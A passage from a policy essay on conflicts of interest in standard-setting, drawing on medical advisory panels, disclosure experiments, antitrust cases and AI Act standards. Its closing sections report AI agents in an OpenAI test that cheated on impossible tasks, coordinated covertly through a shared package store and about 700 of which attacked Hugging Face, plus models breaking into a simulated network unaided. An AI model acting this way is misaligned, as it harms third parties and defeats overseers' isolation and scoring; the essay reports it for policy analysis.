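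Refusing a finished standard also hurts companies that had nothing to do with its faults, because they lose a safe way to comply. The pressure to accept a mediocre text grows as the start of the legal duties approaches. In late 2027 a committee might reasonably expect the Commission to cite a weak standard rather than leave thousands of firms without one. A draft common specification, ready for use if the standard fell short, would make the threat of refusal more believable. Paying for a draft that might never be used is still better than discovering in 2027 that there is no alternative.

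The objection that lobbyists would simply move to the authority is partly right. A company that now has to win over several national standards bodies might find it easier to lobby one unit in Brussels. The workshops for developers during the drafting of the Code of Practice are a small example of how public drafting can give companies special access.

Lobbying of the Commission is easier to trace, however. EU law gives people a right to request documents that the Commission holds, subject to exceptions. The Commission could tell Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no minutes from JTC 21, but it would find it harder to say the same about its own drafts. The European Ombudsman can also investigate how the Commission does its work, but not CEN or CENELEC. Member states also vote on common specifications, so persuading the Commission's drafters wouldn't be enough.

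None of this helps if the authority itself wants a lenient standard. The Commission has to make the AI Act work while also trying to reduce the burden on European business, and a demanding standard can look like a failure to reduce that burden. A company wouldn't need to capture the officials who check the standards if their superiors had already decided that the AI Act is too strict.

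## Which rules have been shown to change what standards say

Supporters of disclosure, balance, exclusion and public control disagree about what changes the text of a standard, and standards committees publish too little to show who is right. There is better evidence from medicine, where expert panels regularly decide whether to recommend a drug and researchers can often find out which members have financial ties to drug companies.

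### Do experts with conflicts give different advice?

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies that compared how often documents favoured a drug or device when the people who produced them had financial ties to industry and when they did not. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. If panels without ties recommend 50 of every 100 drugs, a relative risk of 1.26 means panels with ties recommend 63.

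| What the researchers compared | Evidence | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Reports of drug and device advisory committees | 629 reports | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 articles | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 articles | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
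| All four types of document | 13 studies | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |

The intervals show which values fit the data reasonably well, and for guidelines they include no difference. The combined result is clearer, but the researchers added it after their planned analyses, and it includes editorials, which no committee votes on. The figure for individual votes is probably the most relevant to standards. If 50 in 100 members without ties vote for a drug, about 57 in 100 members with ties do. That difference could change the result of a close vote but not of a lopsided one.

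These findings don't prove that financial ties change experts' judgment. Companies may hire experts who already like their products. Ties may also be more common in fields where the new drugs are good, and panels in those fields would recommend more drugs even if every member judged honestly. Fifteen of the 21 studies didn't adequately account for such differences. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes that how much conflicts influence recommendations "remains uncertain".

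The review may also understate the difference, because eleven of the studies relied entirely on what the documents disclosed. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, a study of 45 Danish guidelines, found conflicts for 53 per cent of the guideline authors, though only one guideline disclosed any. When researchers count a panel with undisclosed conflicts as having none, the two groups look more alike than they are.

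Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents where most authors had ties and those where only a minority did. This finding would weaken the case for balance rules if it were solid, but it is based on very little data. None of the studies could show whether a conflicted chair matters more than a conflicted ordinary member. That is a serious gap for standards, because a project leader can have far more control over the text than anyone else.

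The largest set of voting data comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with ties only to a drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug compared with members without ties. If half of the members without ties voted in favour, about 60 per cent of those with ties only to the maker would. Members who sat on advisory boards only for the maker had 4.97 times the odds, so about 83 per cent of them would vote in favour on the same assumption.

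Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with ties to neither (odds ratio 1.16). The gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that rival loyalties cancel out. If they did, that would be a reason to keep competing companies on a committee.

A more recent review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, looked at 18 studies and found only mixed evidence that members' ties affect how they vote. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Much of this could be selection, since a company that pays patients' travel costs will presumably choose patients its drug has helped, and the committee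 can then get a misleading picture even if each of them is sincere.

A company's engineer on a standards committee depends on the company for her whole salary, which is a closer tie than most of these advisers have. The medical figures may therefore understate the effect of employment. But the other committee members know who she works for, which may reduce her influence.

### What happened when the FDA tightened its rules

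GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains how the FDA handles conflicts of interest among committee members. Before a meeting, members fill in a confidential form about investments, grants, contracts and other ties, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If FDA staff find a conflict, they can recuse the member from the meeting or seek a waiver, for example because the agency's need for her expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. The FDA must publish each waiver and the reasons for it at least 15 days before the meeting.

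A 2007 law capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and researchers found that it then granted fewer. Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed suggest that conflicts also became less common among members, though not among public speakers. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

There is some evidence that the change also affected the advice. Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed one study that covered only meetings from 2008 onwards, and it found a weaker link between ties and favourable recommendations than the three studies that included earlier years. They suggest that the FDA's stricter criteria might explain the difference. This is plausible, but it depends on a single study, and the later meetings also considered different drugs.

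At 17 meetings on painkillers between 2018 and 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations and recorded only 15 recusals, or 3 per cent. It also granted one financial waiver and let members take part seven times despite concerns that they might appear biased. The low number could mean that staff avoid inviting experts with conflicts of interest, or that they are lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on assessing financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it by March 2026.

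In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allows. These representatives had no vote, so researchers could use the change to test whether speaking in meetings is enough to influence a committee. They could compare the questions members asked and the advice they gave on similar drugs before and after the representatives left. Companies would still present their own products at the meetings, though, so finding no change wouldn't show that what industry says has no effect.

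The FDA can also reject a committee's advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency usually agreed with its advisers between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the agency favoured approval more often than the advisers did. It may have had good reasons, such as new data or a narrower use for the drug. Still, a public authority that approves standards may not always be the stricter party.

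### When disclosure backfires

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. People don't discount conflicted advice as much as they should, and disclosure may make advisers feel free to exaggerate. An adviser may think the other person has had fair warning, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) calls moral licensing. She may also exaggerate to make up for the discount she expects, which the same paper calls strategic exaggeration.

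Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest, using a grid of 900 dots. They told 97 advisers that 409 of the dots were filled. Each adviser then sent a recommendation to a partner who could see only nine dots. The partner earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number, while the adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When partners didn't know about the advisers' incentives, 33 per cent of advisers gave biased advice. When advisers had to disclose them, 67 per cent did. Partners' estimates were on average 100 dots too high with disclosure and 14 too high without it.

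Disclosure had a very different effect when advisers could avoid the conflict. In another experiment, 101 advisers chose between being paid for an accurate estimate and being paid for a high one. Without disclosure, 63 per cent chose to be paid for a high estimate, but only 33 per cent did so when they had to disclose it. The partners of advisers who had to disclose were also more likely to get the number right (35 per cent against 14 per cent).

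The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is useful for standards committees. A consultant can turn down an AI developer as a client if she knows the committee will hear about it. Firm A's engineer can't avoid her conflict without changing jobs, so making her declare it at every meeting might do nothing, or even make her feel freer to argue for the firm's test set.

The way people learn of a conflict of interest also affects whether they follow biased advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which some advisers earned a reward only if their partners chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers kept quiet about the reward, 52 per cent of partners followed the bad advice, compared with 81 per cent when advisers disclosed it. Partners trusted the advice less after disclosure, but felt awkward about denying advisers their reward. In further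 experiments, the share who followed the advice fell from 84 to 52 per cent if the disclosure came from a third party, and from 88 to 50 per cent if partners could change their minds after the adviser had left.

ISO asks participants to declare their interests aloud at the start of a meeting, which resembles the form of disclosure that worked worst. A committee's secretariat could instead circulate a written list of interests beforehand and let members send in their views afterwards.

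It is unclear how far these results carry over. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) point out that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had conflicting results, and argue that the favourable ones often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In a field trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, researchers wrote to patients before appointments about their doctors' industry ties. Afterwards 57 per cent of the patients knew about the ties, but their trust in the doctors was no lower than in a control group.

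Sah also found that disclosure improved advice when professional norms put clients first and made it worse when they favoured self-interest. Standards experts have mixed norms, since ISO treats them both as independent individuals and as representatives of stakeholders. They also know far more than the patients or the people guessing dots, so a rival's engineer who hears about a conflict of interest may know which clause to check.

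### Balance rules that organisations ignored

Medical organisations have also tried to limit the number of experts with conflicts of interest on a panel. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* includes 41 organisations that required a majority of each guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them, or 61 per cent, still produced at least one guideline in which most committee members disclosed financial ties to industry. The rule can't have had much effect on the content of those guidelines, because the organisations didn't follow it.

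The American Psychiatric Association had a similar experience when it revised its manual of mental disorders. It adopted a new policy on conflicts of interest, but the share of task force members with ties to drug companies rose from 57 per cent for the previous edition to nearly 70 per cent, according to the *PLoS Medicine* editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012). The policy didn't necessarily cause the increase, some of which could be due to better reporting.

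Adding members of the public may not restore the balance either. The consumer and patient representatives that the FDA appoints seldom have direct ties to drug companies, but many belong to groups that may. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68 per cent of patient organisations receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and 12 per cent get more than half their funding from industry. This is an argument for paying public-interest participants from public funds, as the EU does in standardisation, and for asking them about their funding as well.

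### IARC's rule for experts with conflicts

IARC, WHO's cancer agency, can use the knowledge of experts with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. It convenes working groups to judge whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* explains that IARC looks for the best-qualified scientists with no real or apparent conflict of interest to serve as members of these groups. Only these members may chair the meeting and its subgroups or vote on the classification.

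An expert who has important knowledge but also a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist", who informs the discussion but doesn't draft the evaluation or vote on it. Companies can also send observers. Under these rules, Firm A's engineer could explain to the error-rate committee why her tool misreads two-column CVs, but others would write the test.

The rule is a compromise because IARC wants both the best experts and evaluations that nobody can call biased. Companies sponsor many of the studies, so some of the people who know a substance best have worked with its makers. Critics can reasonably worry that a group without these experts will misread the evidence.

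Much of the criticism of IARC from industry and others has been that it showed poor judgement in particular evaluations, such as those of formaldehyde, coffee, the pesticide DDT and radio-frequency radiation. In *IARC Monographs*, a group of scientists replied that IARC had considered 970 agents over four decades and classified only 12 per cent as carcinogenic to humans, another 7 per cent as probably carcinogenic and 52 per cent as not classifiable. They concluded that the process isn't heavily biased towards finding that agents cause cancer.

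These numbers show that the process doesn't condemn nearly everything. They can't show whether 12 per cent is too high or too low, because nobody knows the right share. They are also weak evidence about the rule on invited specialists, because they combine evaluations from before and after it was introduced.

IARC could test the rule with little extra work by asking invited specialists to write down privately how they would have voted. If their answers matched the members' votes over many meetings, the rule would be making little difference to the classifications. If the specialists were consistently more lenient, the gap would show how much the classifications depended on excluding them, though not which group was right.

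Companies also supply some of the evidence that IARC reviews, as they do for pesticides at Codex. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* examined studies from IARC's evaluation of the sweetener aspartame. The NutraSweet Company, which sold aspartame, had funded ten of them, and the industry-backed International Life Sciences Institute had funded six, though such studies may be sound.

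### Hydrolevel and the letter about boilers

American courts have dealt with two cases in which companies used a standards body against a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. In 1971 a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a device that included a time delay.

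The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial" and so avoided having to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.

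The reply went out on ASME's stationery and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel continued to lose business and eventually sold its assets for their salvage value. ASME investigated and decided that its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

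The Supreme Court held that ASME was liable under antitrust law even if the two men had acted only to benefit themselves or their employers. ASME had lent them its reputation and was in the best position to prevent the abuse. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible.

A balance rule would not have helped here, because two people in a society of more than 90,000 members were enough. A rule barring James and Hardin from any role in a question about a competitor's product would have stopped them if they had obeyed it. The case also shows that a company can influence a published standard through official interpretations of it.

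### Allied Tube and the 230 voters

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) was about the tubes that carry electrical wires through buildings. Nearly all were steel. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic tubes asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve them in its electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority vote of the members at the association's annual meeting.

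Steel companies had already agreed at trade association meetings to bring as many voters as possible, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. They recruited 230 people to join the fire association and vote against plastic. Allied, the largest producer of steel tubes, supplied 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164.

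The fire association's board rejected an appeal because nobody had broken the association's rules. A jury still found that Allied had subverted the process, and awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The Supreme Court agreed that following a private body's rules isn't a sufficient defence. It also refused to treat the campaign as protected political lobbying, because the association was private and its voters included people with a financial stake in the result.

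Allied had some good points. There was scientific reason at the time to fear that burning plastic tubes would give off toxic fumes, and the jury accepted that Allied partly believed the tubes were unsafe. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Allied's lawyer pointed out that the jury had not found the vote decisive and that the plastic manufacturer had received a full appeal.

The fire association approved plastic tubes for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. The plaintiff wanted these changes, but it is hard to credit the lawsuit for them. The first came before the trial started, and new evidence about fire safety could have persuaded the association.

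Antitrust law is also better at protecting competitors than the public. Philip Morris and BAT could agree to leave the ordinary cigarette test unchanged because neither lost business by it. If every maker of CV-screening software prefers a lenient test, no excluded rival will sue, and job applicants harmed by the test will struggle to bring an antitrust case.

### Grading the rules

The table gives the best case for and against each rule. As before, levels 1 to 4 are participation, procedure, text and real-world outcomes. The last column rates the evidence that the rule changes a standard's text.

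| Rule | Best case | Best counter-case | Highest level shown | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fewer advisers accepted avoidable conflicts in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments | Biased advice doubled when the conflict was unavoidable | 2 | Low |
| Balance rule | ANSI can withdraw accreditation from bodies that ignore its limits | Most medical organisations with a majority rule broke it at least once | 1 | Low |
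| Funding of other participants | EU-funded groups did more technical work as their funding grew | Money buys attendance but not votes, and some public-interest groups also take industry money | 1 | Low |
| Recusal | The link between ties and FDA committees' advice looked weaker after 2008 | One study of different meetings is thin evidence | 2 | Low to moderate |
| Exclusion | IARC keeps conflicted experts from drafting and voting; tobacco safeguards go with stricter laws | Companies still fund studies and lobby other ministries, and the correlation may have other causes | 2 | Low to moderate |
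| Separate science | At Codex, a company can't change a safe intake by persuading a delegation | Companies supply much of the safety data | 2 | Low to moderate |
| Independent test methods | Public laboratories wrote a cigarette test with the filter holes blocked | EU law still uses the old ISO test | 3 | High for the laboratories' own text, low for ISO's |
| Outside approval | Europe wrote EN 18286 after the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable | Some committee members also opposed ISO/IEC 42001, and the authority can be more lenient than its advisers | 3 | Moderate |
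| Liability | Courts can punish rigged votes and interpretations even when nobody broke the body's rules | The electrical code began to change before the trial | No clear effect at any level | Low |

The evidence is strongest for outside approval and independent test methods because each case has two texts to compare, and they differ on important points. Both rules also give someone outside the committee control over a text. But the grade for each rule depends heavily on one case. The Commission had a detailed list of legal requirements to check ISO/IEC 42001 against, and the flaw in the cigarette test was unusually easy to understand.

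A low grade means that the evidence for a rule is weak, not that the rule has failed. Balance and disclosure rules are inexpensive and widespread but poorly tested, and they may have small effects that nobody has looked for. No rule has good evidence at level 4, which would require showing that changing the rule led to fewer people inhaling tar or being mistakenly denied a job interview.

### A study of drafts before and after a new rule

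Graham et al. (2025) call for more research on policies other than disclosure in biomedicine. Such research is even scarcer in standardisation, where there seems to be no published study comparing successive drafts from before and after a committee changed its conflict-of-interest rules. Researchers could do such a study using national bodies' comments and the committee's responses to them.

A standards body could test a recusal rule by introducing it in 20 randomly chosen committees, and in another 20 a year later. The rule would bar experts from deciding on comments that directly affect their employer's product. Researchers who didn't know which committees had the rule would then sort the comments by whether they made a requirement stricter, such as by changing "should" to "shall", or weaker. They would also need to know which company, if any, was behind each comment, because the official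 record may name only the country.

Suppose that both groups of committees used to accept 45 per cent of the comments from affected companies that would weaken a standard. After a year, the share is 35 per cent in the group with the rule and 43 per cent in the group without it. The share fell by 10 percentage points with the rule and by 2 without it, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points.

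Companies might respond by sending the same comments through trade associations, so the researchers should also check whether the total number of weakened clauses fell. They would need technical experts to judge whether weakening those clauses was justified, because some company objections are right and a rule that blocks them would make the standard worse.

The standards bodies would have to open confidential drafts and comments to the researchers. They could do so under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals, without naming any expert or company.

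## Can AI safety standards be written without the developers?

People who would keep AI developers out of standard-setting argue that a developer's interests are as opposed to safety as a tobacco company's are to health, and that enough people outside the companies know how to test the most capable models. Both claims must be true for their case to hold, because a committee without developers will write bad tests if nobody else has the knowledge, and excluding developers gains little if their incentives are tolerable.

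### Are AI developers like tobacco companies?

A developer usually earns more by releasing a model sooner, and demanding safety tests take time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He noted that Amodei, though very concerned, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

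AI companies also use some of the tobacco industry's methods. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that help companies capture regulation, drawing partly on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies. They include lobbying, jobs for former officials, funding for research, and industry consortia that set standards without other interested groups. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, and only 11 of the articles contained none.

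The articles weren't a random sample of AI news, however. The researchers took 25 from their own collection of articles about regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, with words such as "antitrust", "rule" or "OpenAI" in their titles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, so the totals don't reliably show how common lobbying is.

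Two people labelled each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, which is normal, but the categories evidently leave a lot to judgement. For example, "playing victim" covers public complaints about unfair rules, and the short definition doesn't exclude justified complaints.

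Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of this affected regulation. The study also has no comparison industry. Someone who labelled 100 articles about farm policy the same way would probably find lobbying and complaints about red tape too, and few people would conclude that governments should treat farmers like cigarette companies. The list is useful for knowing what to watch for in a standards committee. But the tobacco guidelines hold that cigarette makers' interests are irreconcilable with health, and similar tactics don't prove that the same is true of AI developers' interests and safety.

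### Where the comparison is weaker

Health ministries want smokers to quit, but few governments want people to stop using AI, and a developer that fixes a dangerous flaw in a model can keep selling it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a commercial interest in promoting AI, but even a small fraction of that would be a benefit that cigarettes don't have.

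This difference shrinks for the most advanced models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by a former OpenAI employee, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risks of superintelligent AI very small. If that is right, no such system would be safe for now, and a company that exists to build them can hardly agree to a standard that says so. The tobacco comparison therefore fits a standard on CV-screening tools poorly, but it is a better fit for a standard on when a company may train a much more powerful model.

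Developers can also suffer when their products cause harm. Cigarette makers seldom did, because lung cancer takes decades to develop and is hard to trace to one brand. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, it was soon publicly known that they were OpenAI's.

A company bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose a 60-day delay would cost a developer $500 million in sales and cut the chance of a $20 billion accident by five percentage points. The delay would reduce the expected damage by 0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for the entire accident, it would gain by waiting. If it had to pay only a fifth, waiting would save it just $200 million, and releasing the model on time would be more profitable.

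Stronger liability would narrow that gap. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability is limited, though, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has.

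Rivalry between developers may also help, and they split over the EU's Code of Practice. But as with Philip Morris and BAT, rivalry protects the public only when a good rule would benefit at least one of the companies.

On balance, AI developers have a serious conflict of interest, but for most products it can be negotiated because it concerns how much to spend on safety and how long to wait before release. Cigarette companies' conflict of interest couldn't be negotiated in the same way because it concerned whether their customers should quit.

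### When a company asks for stricter rules

AI developers sometimes ask for stronger rules, whereas officials could usually guess that a tobacco company wanted weaker ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

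Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its costs are fixed, and that large laboratories can absorb them but companies with many small, customised models cannot. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $50 million spends 40 per cent.

The answer depends largely on who has to comply. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that in October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. That is a fault if only the largest developers are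 dangerous, but not if the danger comes from what a model can do. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is winning the AI race, and that if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. But a company that only wanted protection would be odd to choose other parts of Amodei's plan, which Mowshowitz quotes and mostly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal law.

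In June, another frontier developer asked for something quite different. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the developer's blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. A company that wants to avoid unexpected laws from 50 legislatures would gain a lot from this, even if the federal rules were fairly strict.

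Lifland and Mowshowitz think Anthropic isn't cautious enough, while Sacks thinks its plan is too burdensome. They could all be right, because a rule can be expensive for a small company and still be too lax for a large one.

A company pursuing its own advantage in a standards committee can also improve the standard. Suppose Firm A fixes its CV-screening tool so that it reads scanned documents well, but its rivals' tools still struggle. Firm A will argue for a test with an even mix of typed and scanned CVs, which is what job applicants would want. Researchers who counted only the clauses that companies weakened would miss this improvement, and a committee that rejected the proposal because of who made it would end up with a worse test.

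### What outside evaluators found in 2026

The European Commission has defended industry's place in JTC 21, saying the committee needs industry's expertise. For the most capable models, two investigations in 2026 give some idea of how much outsiders can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks that it builds. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken in during every completed run, with no human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*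 (2026).

The institute built the test itself, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But it needed a developer's cooperation to test the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, because outsiders can't normally do that to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. With the safeguards on, testers learn how well the safeguards work, but may not learn what the model could do for someone who got past them.

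Thesis9 notes that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Both faults limit what the result shows about an attack on an actual company. But they are faults in the simulated network, so the people who fix them need to understand network defence, not how OpenAI trains its models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needed far more from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

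OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

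A committee writing a standard for isolating AI agents could use that finding by requiring testers to check every service the agents share. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so the assessors contributed something the staff didn't already know.

But almost all of METR's evidence came through OpenAI. The company chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

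OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name. Even clever outsiders can make mistakes like this when they have only some of the records.

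METR wants evaluators conducting a thorough investigation to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer could provide all of this without helping to write a standard. It can also refuse, as Karpf points out in response to Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors, who have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank.

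### Experts with their own conflicts

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with developers, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An evaluator can therefore have a conflict of interest without receiving a fee, because it hopes to get access again. A government institute that relies on voluntary access has the same problem, even if taxpayers cover its salaries.

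In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic proposes that governments and industry set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have money and access. Evaluators need both, but if developers help decide who is qualified and who gets paid, evaluators known for harsh reports may struggle to find work.

University researchers also have ties to AI companies. Birhane and colleagues summarise earlier work on how these companies pay for doctoral students, offer joint grants and employ professors who go on publishing under their university's name. Companies also control much of the data and computing power that research on large models requires. Most of this evidence describes the ties and, unlike the medical research on financial ties, doesn't compare the conclusions of researchers who have them with those of researchers who don't.

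Birhane and colleagues published their paper at a conference they list among those sponsored by large technology companies, so sponsorship didn't keep a very hostile paper out. Sponsorship may have more effect on what researchers choose to study, which is much harder to observe. The lead author's laboratory is funded by foundations, which also have preferences.

Former employees know how a company trains and tests its models, and they no longer have to please a manager. But some may still own shares in the company or have agreed to keep its information confidential. Others left because they thought the company was reckless, and they could be better informed about its failures or too quick to suspect them.

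Former laboratory engineers' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had got through its hardened network. An engineer who left a laboratory in the spring might badly underestimate what its models can do now.

Current employees don't always want what their employer wants. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A company engineer on a standards committee may privately favour a stricter test than her employer does, but the employer chooses which employees to send.

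### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Knowing how to measure a risk doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much of it other people should bear. Suppose a committee wants to test whether a model's safeguards stop it from breaking into a hardened network, and the model fails in all 12 attempts. A model that succeeded 22 per cent of the time would produce that result in about one such test in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). To rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

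An expert can work this out and say what 300 runs would cost. But whether society should accept a 1 per cent success rate depends on how bad a break-in would be, how useful the model is and who would suffer. An OpenAI engineer has no better claim to settle that than a hospital manager whose network might be the target.

The two kinds of question get mixed up in practice. The designer of the simulated network has to decide whether it has a security team and how long the model may keep trying. These seemingly technical choices can determine which models pass, so the designer should at least have to explain them to whoever sets the limit.

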